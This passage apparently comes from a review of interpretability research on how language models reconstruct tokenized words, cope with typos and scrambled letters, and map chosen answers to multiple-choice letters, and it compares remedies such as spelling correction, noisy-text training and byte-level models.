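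In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama2-7B internally rebuilds a word from its pieces. They took words that the model's tokenizer keeps whole and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which token in the vocabulary had the vector closest to that of the last piece. At the best layer, around the fifteenth of 32, the closest token was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they instead swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the figure was about 40%. If typos split words about as awkwardly as the random splits did, splitting explains at most a third of the failures on words with typos, and the wrong letters explain the rest.

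Words that are normally split into several tokens have no single vector in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from such a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time, but for 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The researchers conclude that models have an inner lexicon that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but still incomplete.

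They also took words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", and removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. The share of words that the model rebuilt fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of other outputs made little difference. When they did the same to split country names, the model's accuracy on questions about their capitals fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed random outputs. So the feed-forward networks help to rebuild split words, and the model relies on the rebuilt word to answer.

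Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps more exactly, again mainly in Llama2-7B. They scored each split word by how closely its vector near the end of the model matched the one it would have had as a single token. Some splits scored much higher than others: "poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

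Their method, activation patching, copies one part's output from a successful word into the computation for a failed one. They then measured how far the failed word's vector moved toward that of the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{similarity after copying} - \text{similarity before}}{\text{similarity in the successful run} - \text{similarity before}}$$

The average similarity was about 0.43 before copying and 0.95 in the successful runs, so closing 53% of the gap raises it to roughly 0.71. The table shows the results for pairs of words that share one piece.

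| Shared piece | Example | Copying the attention output | Copying the feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po·or, err·or | 53% | At most 28% |
| First | fo·lder, fo·od | 1% | 53% |

When two words have different first pieces, attention carries different information to the last piece, so copying its output has an effect. When the first pieces are the same, attention carries nearly the same information for both words, and the difference arises when the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece. Both steps happen in the second layer, where the feed-forward network runs right after attention. Attention also carries information between ordinary words, but copying its output for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6% of the gap.

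Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all 12 models they tested. Models that encode the distance between tokens directly mostly completed these steps within one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. In Llama2-7B, the process took until about the seventh layer for words split into six tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieval from a store of words, but Busigin and Pinter disagree. When they gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They would have expected a sudden jump if the model were looking up an entry. Kaplan and colleagues had already allowed for a "soft" lexicon that builds a word from several vectors, which narrows the disagreement.

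Failing to reconstruct a split word affects what the model writes next. For the fifth of split words that the model reconstructed best, its most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth it reconstructed worst. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" next, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

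*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why typos are harder than unusual splits. Kamoda and colleagues examined GPT-2's weights without running the model, and found that attention in the first layer favors tokens that are close together and tokens that often form a word, such as "Liber" before "tarian". "You" and "neg" do not normally form a word, so attention may connect them more weakly. This is a guess, since Kamoda and colleagues did not study typos or intervene in the model. Busigin and Pinter did intervene, but only with correctly spelled words, so their account explains how a model joins the pieces of a word but not how it recovers from a wrong letter.

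### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues studied typos by giving models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asking for the word, in this case "cygnet". They used only definitions that the model had answered correctly, and inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. To separate the effect of the typo from the effect of splitting the word into tokens, they added a control in which the word was spelled correctly but split into the same number of tokens ("y" and "oung").

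A neuron here is a single number inside a feed-forward network. Tsuji and colleagues gave each neuron *n* a score based on its average activity *s<sub>n</sub>* for the three kinds of input:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and switched them off by setting them to zero. The table shows accuracy on clean definitions and on definitions with one typo.

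| Model | Nothing off (clean / typo) | Random neurons off (clean / typo) | Typo neurons off (clean / typo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 93% | 99% / 96% | 93% / 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% / 95% | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but switching them off reduced accuracy at least as much on clean text as on text with typos (16 points against 13 in the smallest model). If they mainly repaired typos, accuracy on clean text should have fallen less. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons also handle general features of grammar and word structure, and add that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disturb.

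The results for attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part, are weaker still. Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 1.5% of heads whose behavior changed most with typos. In the 27B model, this lowered accuracy on clean text to 69%, but switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 35%. They ran each experiment once, so a few vital heads in the random sample could have caused the larger drop.

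All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Earlier research links these layers to processing the wider sentence, so Tsuji and colleagues suggest that models use context there to repair typos. Their evidence is correlational, and the results of a study that removed the context weigh against this explanation.

### Word form and context

*Word Form Matters* tested whether context helps models recognize scrambled words. It scrambled the inner letters of long words in encyclopedia passages and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. It then compared the vector for each scrambled word's last token with that of the intact word in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the two vectors were almost the same by the last layer, but when all of them were scrambled, the similarity reached only about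 0.5. Removing the context made almost no difference in either case.

When a word was scrambled more heavily, the models paid more attention to its pieces, but they did so in the same way whether or not there was any context. People, by contrast, supposedly shift toward context as the damage grows, but the paper cites other research for this and did not test people itself.

The choice of words may explain much of this result. All of them had at least ten letters, and a long word, when scrambled, rarely resembles more than one real word. "Relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship", so context could add little. A better test would use short words that become ambiguous when scrambled, such as "form" and "from".

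Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words that could be mistaken for another when their inner letters are scrambled. They used the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Of nearly 1.1 million distinct words, only 1,372, or about one in 800, share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another word. But these include very common words such as "from", "there" and "could", so together they account for about 2.5 million of the roughly 100 million words in the corpus, or about one in 40.

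Context is usually enough to identify the right word. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out the ambiguous words and had BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly in 96.6% of about 2.55 million sentences. The rest of each sentence was clean, so the test measures how much information the context contains but doesn't show whether a model would use it in a message full of typos. BERT did badly on some rare words. It chose correctly between "spectre" and "sceptre" only 39% of the time, and in a sentence about an ash cloud it chose "could" over "cloud".

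### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model has to decide which option is right and then produce its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the two steps happen at different positions in the prompt.

Wong and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the winning option from the model's vectors. In two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, a probe could already identify the winner at the line break after the last option, before the request for an answer. The researchers then shuffled the letters but left the texts in place, so a list might run C, A, D, B. At the line break, the probe could still identify the position of the winning text but not its letter. At the words that introduce the answer, in the model's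 later layers, it could identify the letter but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to choose the content first and look up the letter afterwards.

A probe shows only that the information is present, so Wong and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by replacing the part of the vector that the probe reads. This changed the letter as expected when done right before the answer, but had almost no effect at the line break after the last option. However, replacing the entire vectors after individual options moved the answer's score at least 70% of the way in seven of eight set-ups, so the answer depends on something stored there. The evidence for the late step therefore comes from a fairly precise intervention, but the evidence for the early choice, in the form the probe detects, is only correlational.

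Earlier work focused on the answer letter. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, which are attention heads that attend to the right letter and raise its score. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, extended this to open models by copying vectors between two versions of a question with the right option in different places. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the output of one of the 32 layers switched the letter, and a single attention head produced most of that effect. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, two of the three models at first favored A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the given labels only in a late layer. This may be why unusual labels sometimes lower accuracy.

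Wiegreffe and colleagues also showed that a model can choose the wrong letter even when it can give the right answer in words. They used questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested named the color correctly 100% of the time when answering in words, but some of the smaller ones often failed when they had to answer with a letter.

For example, suppose the question about the whale and the shark lists the whale as B. The model correctly picks the whale, which adds 2 to B's score, but its habit of answering A adds 3 to A's score. With softmax at temperature 1, A gets 73% and B gets 27%, so the model answers "A" and appears to have mistaken a shark for a mammal. On an easy question, the choice might add 6 instead of 2, and the habit would no longer change the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found smaller gaps between the letters'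 scores on harder tests, which fits the earlier finding that answers change mostly on questions that are difficult for the model.

It is less certain whether real letter preferences arise this way. The best evidence comes from Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao, who found that GPT-2 models tend to answer "A" and that changing a single vector in the feed-forward weights greatly reduced this tendency. Their evidence comes from an intervention, but GPT-2 dates from 2019. Wong and colleagues did not measure preferences for letters or positions, so their study cannot show how much of the effect of option order arises while a model compares the options and how much while it looks up the letter. They did find that shuffling the letters changed the internal representation of the labels much more in Qwen3-8B than in Llama, where the representation mostly followed the order of the list. Such a difference could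 help explain why studies of different models disagree about whether letters or positions matter more.

### Unstable combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, explain brittleness through combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To measure such an effect, Qin and colleagues mask words and record how the score of the right answer changes. If *v* is the logarithm of the odds of that answer with only certain words visible, the interaction of a set of words *S* is

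$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

The interaction between two words is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If these scores are 3.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.3.

Researchers tested 50 open models with prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions between words switched from supporting the right answer to opposing it, or the reverse, and fewer than 7% stayed about the same. Most were unstable even when the answer did not change. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when prompts included worked examples. They were less stable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. All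 four factors mainly affected interactions between small numbers of words.

This describes the instability more than it explains it. The formula guarantees that the interactions add up to the model's score, so the match is no evidence that the model computes its answer this way. The measure also uses relative change, so a weak interaction that doubles counts as much as a strong one that doubles. It may not carry over to typos, since Qin and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models less sensitive to templates and paraphrases, but Zhao and colleagues found no such benefit for typos.

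### Remedies for typos

Each remedy acts on a different part of the process, and most of them can remove something that the model needs.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling first | The tokenizer receives the intended word. | Rare words, and clues about the writer |
| Train on noisy text | The model gets practice at rebuilding damaged words. | Small differences in spelling that matter |
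| Read bytes instead of tokens | A typo leaves most of a word's units unchanged. | Nothing |
| Average over option orders | Steady preferences for a letter or place cancel out. | The meaning of a deliberate order |
| Answer in full text | The model no longer has to find a letter. | Letters that other options refer to |

Correcting the spelling removes errors before they reach the model, and a language model can do this well. GPT-4 repaired more than 95% of the damage in Cao and colleagues' scrambled sentences. Sperduti and Moreo report that in 2019 Pruthi and colleagues made a program that rates sentiment more resistant to several kinds of misspelling by putting a spelling corrector in front of it.

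A spelling corrector is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose 20% of messages contain typos, and the typos lower accuracy on those messages by 4 points, for an overall loss of 0.8 points. A corrector that prevents three-quarters of this loss gains 0.6 points, so it stops being worthwhile if it turns more than 6 in every 1,000 answers from right to wrong. It will tend to make mistakes on names and rare words, as BERT did with "spectre". Given "hydraxyzine", a corrector would pick one of two drugs without indicating to the model that the message was ambiguous. A safer design gives the model both the original and the corrected text, and asks the user when two corrections are plausible.

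A program could also correct only the words that the model fails to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on the vectors from an early layer to predict which words the model would fail to rebuild. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. In practice it would do worse, because they tested it only on the best and worst fifths of the words. All the words were also spelled correctly.

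Developers can instead train the model on noisy text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a version that takes few resources, splitting some tokens at random without changing the spelling. A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned this way handled unusual splits much better, without losing accuracy on normally split text. A moderate amount of extra splitting was enough. But this method only trains a model to join pieces, and wrong letters seemed to do more harm than splitting in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Training on real typos would cover both problems. It could also teach the model to overlook one-letter differences such as "now" and "not", so anyone who does this should repeat the tests for semantic brittleness afterwards.

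Sperduti and Moreo removed the order of inner letters entirely. They trained small BERT models on Wikipedia text in which the inner letters of every word of four or more letters were sorted alphabetically. "Problem" and "probelm" both become "pbelorm", so swapping inner letters can no longer affect the model, but "form" and "from" also become identical. The table gives the average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, and the score on its one test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

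| Training text | Training steps | GLUE average | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.138 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.083 |

With four times the training, the model with sorted inner letters almost caught up on average. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the inner letters preserves most of the information and that sorting all the letters destroys some of it. But they did not train the normal model longer, and it would probably have improved too, so the gap under equal training may be larger than 0.003. The grammar scores were low for every model and lowest for those with sorted letters. Sorting also doesn't help with wrong or missing letters.

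A byte-level model has no vocabulary of words or word pieces. It reads the bytes in which a computer stores text, one for each English letter. In "breakgast", eight of the nine bytes are still right, so the model keeps most of the evidence for "breakfast". *TokSuite* supports this reasoning indirectly with its result that smaller pieces make tokenizers less vulnerable. A direct test would give a byte-level model and a token-based one the same training, then compare them on the same typos.

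A byte-level model has to process longer sequences than a token-based one. If an average token holds four letters, the same English text becomes four times as many units. Attention compares each unit with all the earlier ones, so it makes about 16 times as many comparisons, unless the design groups the bytes again. Chinese characters usually take three bytes each. A byte-level model also has to assemble every word from its letters, including correctly spelled words that a token-based model gets whole. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* proposes keeping the tokens and adding information about their spelling to the vectors, which doesn't lengthen the sequence.

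### Remedies for letters and order

Averaging over option orders corrects for a model's letter preference even when that preference is stronger than its preference for an answer. In the whale example, the model tends to answer A, so it gives the whale only 27% when the whale is option B. When the whale is option A, both preferences favor the same letter, and the whale gets 99%. The average is 63%, so the model now picks the whale.

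Averaging takes one prompt for every order. PriDe needs less computation but does little to stop individual answers from changing. With four orders, averaging removed only about half of the effect in the small Qwen models, and it cannot correct a wrong choice. A model that classifies the shark as a mammal will do so in every order, and averaging only makes the mistake look more certain. Testers should also keep the separate answers, since an average of 63% could come from two similar results or, as here, from two very different ones.

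A model that answers in full text doesn't have to select a letter, so this format should help most when the model can identify the right answer but attaches it to the wrong label. The color questions are the clearest case, because every model answered them correctly in words. The gain will be smaller on harder questions, where the choice itself is uncertain. Models still favored certain positions when Nowak and colleagues combined full-text answers with identical labels, as expected if part of the order effect arises before the model selects a letter. Full-text replies are also longer, and a program has to match them to the options. An option such as "both A and C" is meaningless without labels, so such questions need to keep their letters.
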